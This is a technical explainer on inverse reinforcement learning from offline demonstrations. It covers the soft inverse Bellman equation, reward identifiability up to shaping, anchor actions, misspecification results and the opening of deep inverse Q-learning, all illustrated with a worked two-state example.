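# Recovering rewards from learned action-values with the inverse Bellman equation, using only a fixed set of demonstrations

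## What does it mean to read a reward off action-values?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour, usually that of a competent expert. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible.

Some IRL methods fit an action-value function, or Q-function, to the expert's recorded choices and then compute the reward from it. The Q-function measures how good an action is in the long run. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from an action's Q-value gives the action's immediate reward. This is the Bellman equation, the basic recursion of reinforcement learning, solved for the reward instead of the value. The subtraction is simple, but whether its result is the expert's reward depends on how the expert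 chooses actions and how much a fixed set of demonstrations can reveal about Q.

### Demonstrations without rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent in state s picks an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). These probabilities, called the dynamics, depend only on the current state and action. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the return is the sum of all the weighted rewards. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-function Q(s,a) of a policy is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The value V(s) is the expected return from s before the agent picks an action.

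In the offline (or batch) setting the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, writes the data of the inverse problem as triples (s, a, s′): where the expert was, what the expert did, where that led. There is no column for the reward. Kang also assumes that the triples come from the expert's occupancy measure, the discounted distribution of state-action pairs that a policy visits:

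(1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

An action that the expert avoids therefore hardly appears in the data, and neither does the place it would have led to.

### Why want the reward as well as the policy?

Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to copy the expert. It fits a policy to the expert's actions by supervised learning, without using the dynamics. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual objection: small errors carry the learner into states that the expert never visited, where it errs more. This is a reason to use the dynamics, but one could use them without caring about the reward.

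Some users want the reward itself. Kang's examples include a labour economist who wants the utility function behind workers' choices between job offers, and a health economist who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit. A cloned policy would give either of them only a description of what people do, which they already have in their data.

Another reason to infer a reward is that it may still hold after circumstances change. A policy is a fixed set of responses. If the roads change, a driver's old responses may be wrong even though the driver's preferences are the same. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, compared IRL with plain classification of the expert's actions and got mixed results. In theory, estimating a reward seemed only to add errors, because their bound on the loss from classification was tighter than the known bound for an IRL algorithm.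 But the classification bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)². At the discount of 0.99 used in their experiments, a 1% classification error already makes the bound as large as the biggest possible gap between any two policies, so the theory does little to settle which approach is better.

Their experiments used randomly generated MDPs. Classification did well when every state-action pair had its own randomly drawn reward, but IRL did better when the reward was sparse or depended only on the state, where classification did badly. The advantage of IRL was even clearer when they perturbed the dynamics after the demonstrations. However, the IRL methods could use full knowledge of the dynamics to turn their reward into a policy, and offline data do not provide that knowledge.

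### From entropy-regularized choice to the soft Bellman equation

These methods assume a Boltzmann-rational expert, who picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/temperature). Better actions are more likely, and the odds depend on how much better they are. If the expert always took the best action, an observer would learn which action has the highest Q-value but not by how much.

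This rule can look like a convenience that somebody pulled out of the air, but it follows from a simple maximization. Suppose that an agent faces several actions with values x_a and chooses a probability q_a for each. It wants a high expected value and also likes to keep its choice spread out, which the entropy H(q) = −Σ q_a log q_a measures: zero when one action has all the probability, and log n when n actions share it equally. So it solves

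maximize Σ_a q_a x_a + H(q), subject to Σ_a q_a = 1.

The objective is strictly concave, and one first-order condition settles it. With η as the multiplier on the constraint,

x_a − log q_a − 1 − η = 0.

Hence log q_a equals x_a up to a constant that all the actions share, and making the probabilities sum to one gives

q_a = exp(x_a) / Σ_b exp(x_b).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives x_a − log q_a = log Σ_b exp(x_b) for every action a. The maximized objective is the q-weighted average of these identical terms, so the best attainable value of the choice is log Σ_b exp(x_b), the log-sum-exp of the action values.

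Now let the agent face such a choice at every step, and let it collect, besides the rewards, a discounted entropy bonus for each state it passes through. Its Q-function counts the bonuses still to come as part of the return. The one-state result applies with Q(s,a) in the place of x_a, and Kang derives from it the soft value, the expert's policy and the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

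π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)].

The expectation is over next states s′. For any bounded reward, exactly one bounded Q satisfies the last equation. If two Q-functions differ by at most d everywhere, their soft values also differ by at most d, because adding d to every action's value adds exactly d to the log-sum-exp. Discounting then reduces this difference to at most γd, so repeatedly applying the right-hand side makes any two bounded starting guesses converge to the same Q.

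The ordinary, or hard, Bellman equation uses max Q(s′,a′) where the soft one uses V(s′). The soft value is at least as large as this maximum and, because of the entropy bonus, can exceed it by up to the logarithm of the number of actions.

All of this assumes a temperature of 1. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves the expert's action probabilities unchanged, so we cannot infer both from the expert's choices. Fixing the temperature sets the reward's unit.

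These equations can hold even if the expert does not enjoy randomness. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice derived them from a model in which the agent is a strict maximizer, but each action's payoff includes a momentary shock that the agent sees and the analyst does not. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and unit scale, the observed choice probabilities are again proportional to exp Q, and the values again satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Kang proves that the two models are equivalent and notes that no amount of (s, a, s′) data could distinguish them. A recovered reward therefore doesn't show whether the expert's lapses were whims, mistakes or sensible responses to something missing from the data. It does depend on the assumed form of the noise, which may not match a real expert's behavior.

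### Solving for the reward

Moving one term across the soft Bellman equation gives the inverse Bellman equation:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)], with V(s′) = log Σ_a′ exp Q(s′,a′).

For any Q-function, the right-hand side of the inverse Bellman equation gives the implied reward at every state and action. Computing it requires only the Q-values and the distribution of next states, with no policy search or planning. An offline dataset contains samples from that distribution, usually one next state per visit. Putting the observed s′ into the formula gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the implied reward.

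A problem with two decisions illustrates the equation. Let γ = 0.9. In state A, the expert can "stop", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or "go", which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B. In B, action x gives a reward of 1 and action y gives a reward of 0. Both actions end the episode, and the value after an episode ends is 0.

Working backwards, we get Q(B,x) = 1 and Q(B,y) = 0, because nothing follows either action. The soft value of B is log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313. Going from A gives no immediate reward and leads to B for certain, so Q(A,go) = 0 + 0.9 × 1.313 = 1.182, while Q(A,stop) = 1. At A, the expert chooses go with probability e^1.182 / (e^1.182 + e¹) = 0.545.

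We can now compute the implied rewards from the Q-values alone. For "go", the inverse equation gives 1.182 − 0.9 × 1.313 = 0, which matches the original reward. The three actions that end the episode have no next value to subtract, so their implied rewards are the Q-values themselves.

| State and action | True reward | Q-value | Expert's probability | Reward from the soft inverse | Reward from the hard-max inverse |
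|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stop | 1 | 1 | 0.455 | 1 | 1 |
| A, go | 0 | 1.182 | 0.545 | 0 | 0.282 |
| B, x | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 1 |
| B, y | 0 | 0 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from the hard-max version of the inverse equation,

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[max_a′ Q(s′,a′)].

On the same Q-values, the hard-max inverse gives "go" a reward of 1.182 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.282, although the true reward is 0. The error is 0.9 × 0.313, the discounted difference between the soft value of B and the value of its best action. In general, the hard-max inverse overstates a soft expert's reward by between zero and γ times the logarithm of the number of actions. The error is largest when the expert is heading for a state with many equally good options, so it is not a constant offset.

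The hard-max equation is not wrong in itself. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit et al., 2020) assumes an expert who draws actions from a Boltzmann distribution over Q-values that obey the hard-max Bellman equation. The paper describes this as an approximation in which the expert maximizes entropy at each step without considering the entropy of later choices. With the same rewards, such an expert would have Q(A,go) = 0.9 and choose "go" with probability 0.475, and the hard-max inverse would correctly return 0 for "go". The 0.282 appears when the values come from one equation and the subtraction from the other.

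If the rewards were known, a long enough log would show which equation the expert obeys, because the two equations give different frequencies, 0.545 and 0.475. When the reward is unknown, we can make either equation fit any frequency strictly between 0 and 1 by adjusting the reward, so choosing the soft or the hard equation is an assumption about the expert that the demonstrations alone do not test.

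### One reward for each Q-function, and what that leaves open

The inverse Bellman equation gives one reward for each Q-function. The converse also holds, in two forms that are easy to confuse. The first concerns an expert whose policy is soft-optimal for the reward. The soft Bellman equation has a single solution for each reward, so two different Q-functions can never imply the same reward.

The other form holds the policy fixed. Take any policy π, good or bad, and define the value of a state under it as the expected Q-value plus the entropy of the choice:

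V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)].

When π is the Boltzmann policy for Q, the soft value V^π is the log-sum-exp of Q over actions. Garg and colleagues define the inverse soft Bellman operator as the map from Q to Q − γ E[V^π(s′)]. They prove that this map is a bijection for a fixed policy, so each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward and vice versa.

With finitely many states and actions this is a fact about matrices. List the Q-values in one long vector, with an entry for each state-action pair, and do the same for the rewards. Let P be the matrix whose entry for the pairs (s,a) and (s′,a′) is the probability of reaching s′ from (s,a) and then choosing a′ under π. Let h be the vector of expected entropies at the next state. The inverse equation becomes

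r = (I − γP) Q − γh,

and going back from r to Q means solving a linear system, which has exactly one solution if I − γP is invertible. Suppose that it were not. Then some vector x other than zero would satisfy x = γPx. But every entry of Px is a weighted average of entries of x (or something smaller, where episodes can end), so the largest entry of γPx in absolute value is at most γ times the largest entry of x. With γ below 1, only x = 0 fits. The inverse is the sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, which adds up expected discounted rewards one step at a time.

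In the two-state example, (A,go) is the only pair followed by another action, which is x with probability 0.731 and y with probability 0.269. The matrix part is 1.182 − 0.9 × (0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 0) = 0.524. The entropy of the choice at B is 0.582, which multiplied by 0.9 is also 0.524. Subtracting this from the matrix part gives the reward, 0.

The one-to-one correspondence between Q and r pairs every reward with a Q-function, including rewards under which the expert's policy makes no sense, so it does not imply that watching the expert reveals the reward. If all four rewards in the example are set to zero and the expert's policy is kept the same, a Q-function still exists, with both actions at B worth 0. An agent with those values would choose x and y equally often, but the expert picks x 73% of the time.

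Behaviour reveals the policy, which contains less information than Q. Because π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), the log-odds of two actions equal the difference between their Q-values. If the expert chooses "go" in A 54.5% of the time, "go" is worth 0.182 more than "stop", but the two Q-values could be 1.182 and 1, 0.182 and 0, or 100.182 and 100. The data therefore leave a free constant in every state. The inverse equation subtracts the value of one state from the values in another, so different constants give different rewards, and demonstrations alone do not determine a unique reward.

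### Where the inverse equation came from

The idea of choosing a value function and then computing the cost is older than reinforcement learning. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, trace it to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimality and to a later practice in control engineering, where the designer guesses a function that guarantees stability, treats it as an optimal value function and computes the cost for which it would be optimal. This method uses no data, and Dvijotham and Todorov's contribution was to infer the value function from recorded transitions.

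They worked with a special class of problems in which the controller picks the distribution of the next state directly. A system has passive dynamics p(x′|x), its behaviour when left alone, and a cost q(x) for being in state x. The controller may impose any other transition probabilities, at a price equal to their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the passive ones (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another). If v is the optimal cost-to-go, the optimal controller moves to x′ with probability proportional to p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)). That is a Boltzmann rule again, with next states in the role of actions and a minus sign because v is a cost. For problems that end on reaching a goal state, the Bellman equation solved for the cost reads

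q(x) = v(x) + log Σ_x′ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)).

The OptV algorithm fits v to the observed transitions by maximum likelihood, which in this setting is an unconstrained convex problem, and then applies the formula. Earlier IRL methods had to solve a planning problem repeatedly as they adjusted the reward. Dvijotham and Todorov presented OptV as the first IRL method that never has to solve one.

OptV was compared with three earlier algorithms on grid worlds, with all four given the exact visitation frequencies, as if from unlimited data. The grid worlds were ordinary MDPs, so the model OptV inverted was slightly wrong, but the cost of its inferred policy was only 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it at size 40. OptV was also the fastest of the four. Learning the cost directly gave the same answer but took about 20 times as long.

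In this special class, the policy determines the cost uniquely because the passive dynamics are known and the control cost has a fixed form, which leaves one unknown number per state. By contrast, an ordinary MDP has an unknown reward for every action in every state, and Dvijotham and Todorov note that a continuum of cost functions can then explain the same behaviour.

The work on ordinary MDPs began with classification algorithms, many of which learn a score for each label and output the label with the highest score. If the inputs are states and the labels are the expert's actions, the score looks much like a Q-function. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* starts from this resemblance. *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013) builds a two-step method on it, first training a classifier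 and then obtaining a reward from its scores by regression.

*Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (2014) uses the name "inverse Bellman equation" for the hard-max form. Piot, Geist and Pietquin argue that any score function that ranks the expert's action first in every state is the optimal Q-function of the reward given by the inverse equation, and that the expert's policy is optimal for that reward. To improve the classifier, they computed the one-sample estimate q(s,a) − γ max q(s′,a′) for each recorded transition and penalized its absolute value, assuming that the true reward is sparse. The penalty brings the dynamics into what would otherwise be plain classification, and the method does not need to solve an MDP.

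Piot, Geist and Pietquin generalized this observation in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They showed that the inverse optimal Bellman operator is an explicit bijection between the solutions of imitation learning and those of IRL. The two problems, which people often treated as rivals, are therefore equivalent in this sense.

One weakness of reading a classifier's scores as values is that doubling all the scores doubles the implied reward without changing the classifier's decisions. If only the ranking matters, the size of the gaps between scores is an artefact of training. The Boltzmann assumption removes this freedom because the gaps must then reproduce the observed frequencies, so a gap of 0.182 implies different behaviour from a gap of 0.364. In 2021, Garg and colleagues used the soft form of the inverse operator inside the training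 objective, which reduced a joint search over rewards and policies to a search over Q alone.

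## How much of the reward can demonstrations determine?

Suppose that the dataset is large enough to reveal the expert's policy and the dynamics exactly. The reward still does not follow, because the expert's log-odds fix only the differences between Q-values within a state:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

Economists call this step, from choice probabilities to value differences, Hotz–Miller inversion. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, trace the insight to Hotz and Miller (1993). They credit Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with turning it into a theorem about what can be inferred from choices, which machine learning researchers rediscovered in 2021.

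### The same model in economics

The economists' results carry over because, as Kang proves, dynamic discrete choice with unobserved Gumbel shocks is the same statistical model under different names. Its "conditional choice probabilities" are the policy, its "flow utility" is the reward, and its "choice-specific value" is the Q-function.

The log-sum-exp enters because the largest of several independent Gumbel variables is itself a Gumbel variable. If the variables G_i have unit scale and locations ν_i, then

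Pr(max G_i ≤ x) = Π_i exp(−e^(−(x − ν_i))) = exp(−e^(−x) Σ_i e^(ν_i)),

which is a Gumbel distribution with location log Σ exp(ν_i). With mean-zero shocks, the expected value of the best option is therefore log Σ exp Q(s,a), the soft value. Shocks with some other mean m would add γm/(1 − γ) to every Q-value and leave the choices alone.

### Shaping is the whole of the ambiguity

Take any bounded function Φ of the state and add Φ(s) to every Q-value in s. The soft value also rises by Φ(s), so the two additions cancel in the policy exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). The inverse Bellman equation gives the new reward:

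r̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)].

This change is called shaping. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution for each reward, so the raised Q-values are the Q-function of r̃. An expert with reward r̃ would therefore behave exactly like the original expert.

In the two-state example, raising both Q-values in B by 1 changes the rewards for actions x and y from 1 and 0 to 2 and 1. The soft value of B rises from 1.313 to 2.313, so the implied reward for "go" falls from 0 to 1.182 − 0.9 × 2.313 = −0.9. The expert still goes 54.5% of the time and picks x 73.1% of the time. An observer therefore cannot tell whether B has the lower rewards and no penalty for entering, or the higher rewards and a penalty of 0.9.

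The converse is also true: if the dynamics, the discount and the temperature are known, two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy can differ only by shaping. Kang attributes this result to Magnac and Thesmar for discrete choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved it for entropy-regularized experts. Their first theorem takes any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state, and shows that exactly one reward makes that policy soft-optimal with v as its soft value:

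r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

The converse also holds. If two rewards have the same policy and values v₁ and v₂, subtracting one reward from the other in this form cancels the log-probabilities and leaves a shaping term with Φ = v₁ − v₂.

Cao and colleagues check the result by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown entries. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, one value for each state. The example has four rewards and two observed log-odds, so two numbers are undetermined, V(A) and V(B).

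A constant Φ = c adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, so in a problem that never ends, behaviour does not determine the overall level of the reward. In a problem with a definite end, the value after the end is zero by convention, which forces Φ to be zero there, so a bonus of 1 for every action can change behaviour. In the example, the expert would receive the bonus twice on the route through B and only once for stopping, and would go 75% of the time.

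### When do the missing values matter?

Shaping changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount. Along any path, the added terms Φ(s_t) − γΦ(s_{t+1}), discounted by γ^t, cancel, leaving only Φ(s₀). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the ambiguity causes no problems as long as the model of the expert is right and the reward is used only in the environment where the expert was observed. Every reward consistent with the expert's policy then ranks all policies in the same order.

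Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, point out that log π(a|s) is itself a valid reward, the one with v = 0 everywhere. Behavioural cloning already provides it, so one can skip the recovery step. In the example, this reward is −0.788 for "stop", −0.606 for "go", −0.313 for x and −1.313 for y. Going and then taking x returns −0.606 − 0.9 × 0.313 = −0.888, which is 0.1 worse than stopping. The difference is the same under the true rewards, where going and then taking x returns 0.9 and stopping returns 1.

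This agreement ends when the environment changes. If the road to B is closed, "go" ends the episode. Under the true reward, stopping is still worth 1 and going is worth 0. Under the log-probability reward, going is worth −0.606 and stopping −0.788, so an agent maximizing that reward would go. Its reward for going still includes the value of reaching B, because the subtraction that should have removed that value used V(B) = 0 instead of 1.313. Setting the discount to zero produces the same mistake. One of the main reasons for wanting a reward is that it might still hold after the roads change, and this mistake weakens that reason.

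Skalse and Abate prove a stronger negative result for rewards that may also depend on the next state. For such rewards there is a further ambiguity besides shaping: one can move reward between the possible next states as long as its average stays the same. Suppose that an action leads to either of two states with probability 0.5. Adding 1,000 to the reward for arriving in one and subtracting 1,000 for the other changes nothing. If the probabilities shift to 0.51 and 0.49, the same change is suddenly worth 20. Their theorem covers any difference in the dynamics, even in a single state. Whatever policy the expert follows, the rewards consistent with it can lie as far apart in the new environment as their distance measure allows. (The measure runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1.)

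Restricting rewards to r(s,a) rules out this redistribution, but the demonstrations still don't determine the reward. If the dynamics change, shaping leaves a residual term in the reward equal to γ times the change in E[Φ(s′)]. The demonstrations put no limit on the size of Φ, so any limit has to come from another source.

### Fixing the values with an anchor action

Economists usually supply the missing information by choosing an anchor action in each state and treating its reward as known, usually zero. The anchor is often "do nothing" or an outside option. In Rust's 1987 model of bus-engine replacement, a standard test case in this literature, the anchor is replacing the engine. Magnac and Thesmar's theorem shows that the anchor rewards, the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor together determine the whole reward. Kang's version of the proof also gives a procedure for computing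 it.

Write a₀ for the anchor in state s. The Boltzmann rule gives Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀|s). Because the anchor's reward is zero, the soft Bellman equation gives Q(s,a₀) = γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀]. Equating the two expressions leaves an equation in V alone:

V(s) = γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π(a₀|s).

The equation no longer contains the unknown reward or the log-sum-exp. It is now a linear equation for the value of always taking the anchor action in a problem where the reward at each step is −log π(a₀|s). That reward is large where the expert rarely takes the anchor, which makes sense because the other actions there must be better. Discounting makes the equation a contraction, so it has exactly one bounded solution if the anchor's probability is bounded away from zero. Once V is known, Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) for every action, and the inverse Bellman equation gives r.

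In the example, let the anchors be "go" in A and y in B.

- In B, the anchor ends the episode, so V(B) = −log 0.269 = 1.313. In A, V(A) = 0.9 × 1.313 − log 0.545 = 1.788.
- Adding the log-probabilities gives Q(B,x) = 1, Q(B,y) = 0, Q(A,go) = 1.182 and Q(A,stop) = 1.
- Subtracting the discounted next value from "go" gives 0. The other three rewards equal their Q-values, so all four true rewards come back.

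The method recovers the true rewards because both anchors really had a reward of zero. If the analyst had chosen x, whose true reward is 1, as the anchor in B, then y would have received a reward of −1, and "stop" would have received 0.1 instead of 1. A wrong anchor in one state therefore also distorts the rewards in the states that lead to it.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction because it does not limit which choices the model can represent. That is right for describing behaviour in the observed environment. But predicting choices after a change in the dynamics relies on the anchor being true, and a good fit to the observed choices is not evidence that it is.

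### Other ways to pick one reward

The anchor is a special case of a condition that van der Laan and colleagues write as

Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s),

where the analyst chooses both the weights μ over actions and the target g. Putting all the weight on one action gives an anchor. Equal weights and g = 0 make the rewards in each state average zero. The condition can also encode a known value: if the policy μ has value h(s), the Bellman equation gives g(s) = h(s) minus the discounted h expected at the next state. For any such choice, van der Laan and colleagues prove that exactly one reward satisfies the condition and reproduces the expert's policy.

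All of the following rewards produce the same behaviour in the two-state example.

| Action | True reward (anchors go, y) | Q in B raised by 1 | log π | Zero average | Anchors go, x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stop | 1 | 1 | −0.788 | 0.275 | 0.1 |
| A, go | 0 | −0.9 | −0.606 | −0.275 | 0 |
| B, x | 1 | 2 | −0.313 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, y | 0 | 1 | −1.313 | −0.5 | −1 |

The difference between x and y is 1 in every column, because neither action leads to another state. The difference between "stop" and "go" ranges from 1.9 to −0.18. So if two actions in the same state lead to different states, the demonstrations do not even determine which action has the higher immediate reward.

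The zero-average condition is convenient when no action is an obvious reference, but it is hard to defend as a description of anyone's preferences, because it gives a state where every option is painful the same average reward as a state where every option is pleasant. Outside data are a better source for g. Van der Laan and colleagues describe a medical case in which a separate dataset records states and realized outcomes for people with the same reward function and behaviour policy. The average outcome in each state then supplies g, with the behaviour policy as μ. A training penalty on the size of the reward also selects one reward from the family, though less explicitly.

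Assuming that the reward depends only on the state is a different sort of condition, because the data can contradict it. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward can explain a policy if and only if some function v satisfies

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ (E[v(s′) | s, a] − E[v(s′) | s, b])

for every state and pair of actions. There are usually many more equations than unknown values, so an arbitrary policy will fail. The expert in the example fails at once. Both actions in B end the episode, so a state-only reward would make them equally likely, and the expert picks x 73% of the time.

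If a solution exists, it is unique up to a constant only if the actions lead to sufficiently varied states. For deterministic dynamics, Cao and colleagues give an exact test. Call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state. The demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if every pair of states is connected by a chain of links. A problem that strictly alternates between day states and night states fails this test, because adding c to the reward of every day state and subtracting c/γ from the reward of every night state would not change the expert's behavior.

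Adversarial IRL (Fu et al., 2017) relies on state-only rewards. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from a learner's and is designed to split the classifier's score into a reward and a shaping term. Kang finds that at an exact optimum, with deterministic transitions, the score equals log π(a|s), which Hotz–Miller inversion already provides. Recovering the true reward from this score requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, a well-connected set of states that the data cover, and training that reaches the optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the reward is ambiguous again.

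### Several experts, or one with a deadline

A second expert with the same reward but a different discount can reveal how much of an action's value comes from future rewards. Suppose the second expert in the two-state example has γ = 0. That expert's log-odds in A equal the difference in immediate rewards, which is 1 in favor of "stop". The original expert values "go" 0.182 more than "stop". Together, these give 0.9 V(B) = 1.182, so V(B) = 1.313. The rewards in B must therefore be 1 and 0, and no anchor is needed to find them. The level of the rewards in A remains undetermined because no action leads to A.

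Cao and colleagues prove the general version. If two experts share a reward but differ in their discounts or dynamics, the log-ratio of their policies gives a system of linear equations in the two value functions. When the environments differ enough, the system determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping: the reward cannot be identified if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same result. Counting equations and unknowns suggests that this will be uncommon when there are many actions with varied effects. But if the experts' discounts are 0.90 and 0.91, small errors in the estimated policies would produce large errors in the reward, even if the condition for identification holds. Cao and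 colleagues therefore recommend checking how well-conditioned the equations are.

A single expert with a deadline can serve the same purpose. The expert's policy changes as the deadline approaches but the reward stays the same, so each remaining horizon gives a new set of equations. Extending work by Kim and colleagues, Cao and colleagues show that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if the final payoff is known and the available paths are varied enough. With deterministic dynamics, it is enough that the expert can stay in the initial state, can reach every state from it within d steps, and has a horizon of at least d + 1. The analyst has to observe many complete episodes and record the time remaining at each step.

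These results assume that the discounts are known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines experts whose discounts differ and are unknown. If the assumed discounts are wrong, the set of rewards that reproduces the experts' policies may not contain the true reward. But in the paper's experiments, when there were enough experts, a single reward could fit them all only if the discounts were within a small range. Disagreement among experts can therefore help estimate the discounts too.

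### What if the model of the expert is wrong?

The results so far assume that the expert follows the Boltzmann rule. Cao and colleagues' first theorem implies that we cannot test this assumption from a single expert's choices, since every policy that gives all actions positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. A wrong model of the expert can therefore fit the demonstrations well but produce the wrong reward.

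An unknown temperature is the mildest case. If the true temperature is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, the analyst recovers half the true reward, up to shaping. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this error never changes the ranking of policies, and that no other error in the model of the expert has this property. The result does not cover an expert who is careful in some states and careless in others, because no single temperature describes that expert.

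Skalse and Abate's "maximal causal entropy" model is the soft expert of the soft Bellman equation. Their "Boltzmann-rational" model applies the Boltzmann rule to Q-values from the hard-max equation. The Boltzmann-rational model works for a wider range of experts if the goal is only to recover the right optimal policies, not the full ranking of policies. It then works for any expert who gives every action some probability and takes the optimal actions most often.

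A soft expert need not meet even that condition. In the two-state example, stopping earns 1 and going earns at most 0.9, yet the soft expert goes 54.5% of the time because state B offers an entropy bonus. An analyst using the hard-max model would assign "go" the reward of 0.282 computed earlier and conclude that going and then taking x is optimal, with a return of 0.282 + 0.9 = 1.182. The choice between the soft and hard equations can therefore reverse the recommended action, and the demonstrations cannot determine which equation is correct.

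Demonstrations also fail to determine the reward when the expert is deterministic. Under the Boltzmann rule, if the expert takes one action 99% of the time and another 1%, the Q-gap is log 99, or about 4.6. At 99.9% against 0.1%, it is 6.9. If the expert never takes the second action, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and so is the difference in implied reward. Any finite number a program reports then comes from its regularization, its network or its stopping time. Assuming a strictly optimal expert instead does not help, because optimal choices show only which actions are best. Skalse and Abate (2022) find that the optimality model tolerates no misspecification. In their longer 2024 treatment, they add that, outside the trivial case of one state and two actions, there are always rewards that share the same optimal actions but rank the other policies differently.

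The discount has to be right as well. Suppose that the expert uses γ₁ and the analyst uses γ₂. Keeping the expert's values V in the inverse equation gives

r₂(s,a) = r₁(s,a) + (γ₁ − γ₂) E[V(s′)],

and the analyst's other candidates differ from r₂ by shaping. An analyst who underestimates the expert's patience reads it as an immediate reward for heading towards good states. With an assumed discount of 0.8 in the example, and the right values in B, "go" appears to be worth 0.131 instead of 0. Far-sighted experts make this worse. At a discount of 0.99 values can be 100 times as large as rewards, and an error of 0.01 in the discount can then be as large as the reward itself.

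Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that none of the standard models guarantees even the right optimal policies when the discount or the dynamics are wrong. The only exception for the discount is an environment where actions have no effect on the next state. Researchers often pick the discount somewhat arbitrarily, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct one to give a nearly correct ranking, but they left the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that there is no such general guarantee for any model in which shaping leaves the policy unchanged, including all three standard ones. This is because shaping can make V in the formula above arbitrarily large without changing what the expert does. Outside knowledge about the reward can help if it rules out the bad cases. For example, if only one transition has a nonzero reward,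 the discount no longer affects which policies are optimal.

An expert's habits and biases in one state can distort the rewards inferred in other states. Suppose the expert in the example picks x 90% of the time out of habit, while the true rewards and the behaviour in A stay the same. With "go" and y as anchors, the analyst infers a reward of log 9 ≈ 2.2 for x instead of 1. This raises the inferred value of B to 2.303, which in turn raises the inferred reward for "stop" from 1 to 1.89.

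Real people depart from the model in more systematic ways. Skalse and Abate (2024) mention evidence that people discount hyperbolically (they are disproportionately impatient about short delays) and are sensitive to risk. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate models reduce them. A learner could instead infer the model of behaviour together with the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that favours the simplest joint explanation of a single stream of data.

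## How does deep inverse Q-learning solve for the reward and add constraints?

Demonstrations leave one free constant in every state, so an algorithm that outputs a single reward must fix those constants, deliberately or not. Deep inverse Q-learning is a convenient example because its simplest form needs only logarithms and a small linear system. Kalweit and colleagues published it in 2020 as a family of four algorithms. The simplest needs a known model and a table of states, while the most elaborate uses neural networks, a fixed batch of demonstrations and a list of hard constraints. All four use the hard-max model of the expert.

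### A linear system in every state

The version with a known model is called inverse action-value iteration. Suppose for the moment that we already know the Q-values of every state that can follow s. Define

η(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γ E[max_a′ Q(s′,a′)].

The expert's log-odds between two actions a and b equal Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), and each Q-value is a reward plus γ E[max Q(s′,a′)]. Moving the future terms to the other side gives

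r(s,a) − r(s,b) = η(s,a) − η(s,b).

With n actions, Kalweit and colleagues average this equation over the n − 1 alternatives to a:

r(s,a) = η(s,a) + (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{b≠a} [r(s,b) − η(s,b)].

Writing this for each action gives n linear equations for the n rewards in the state. The coefficient matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −1/(n − 1) everywhere else. It is the same in every state, and only the right-hand side depends on the expert.

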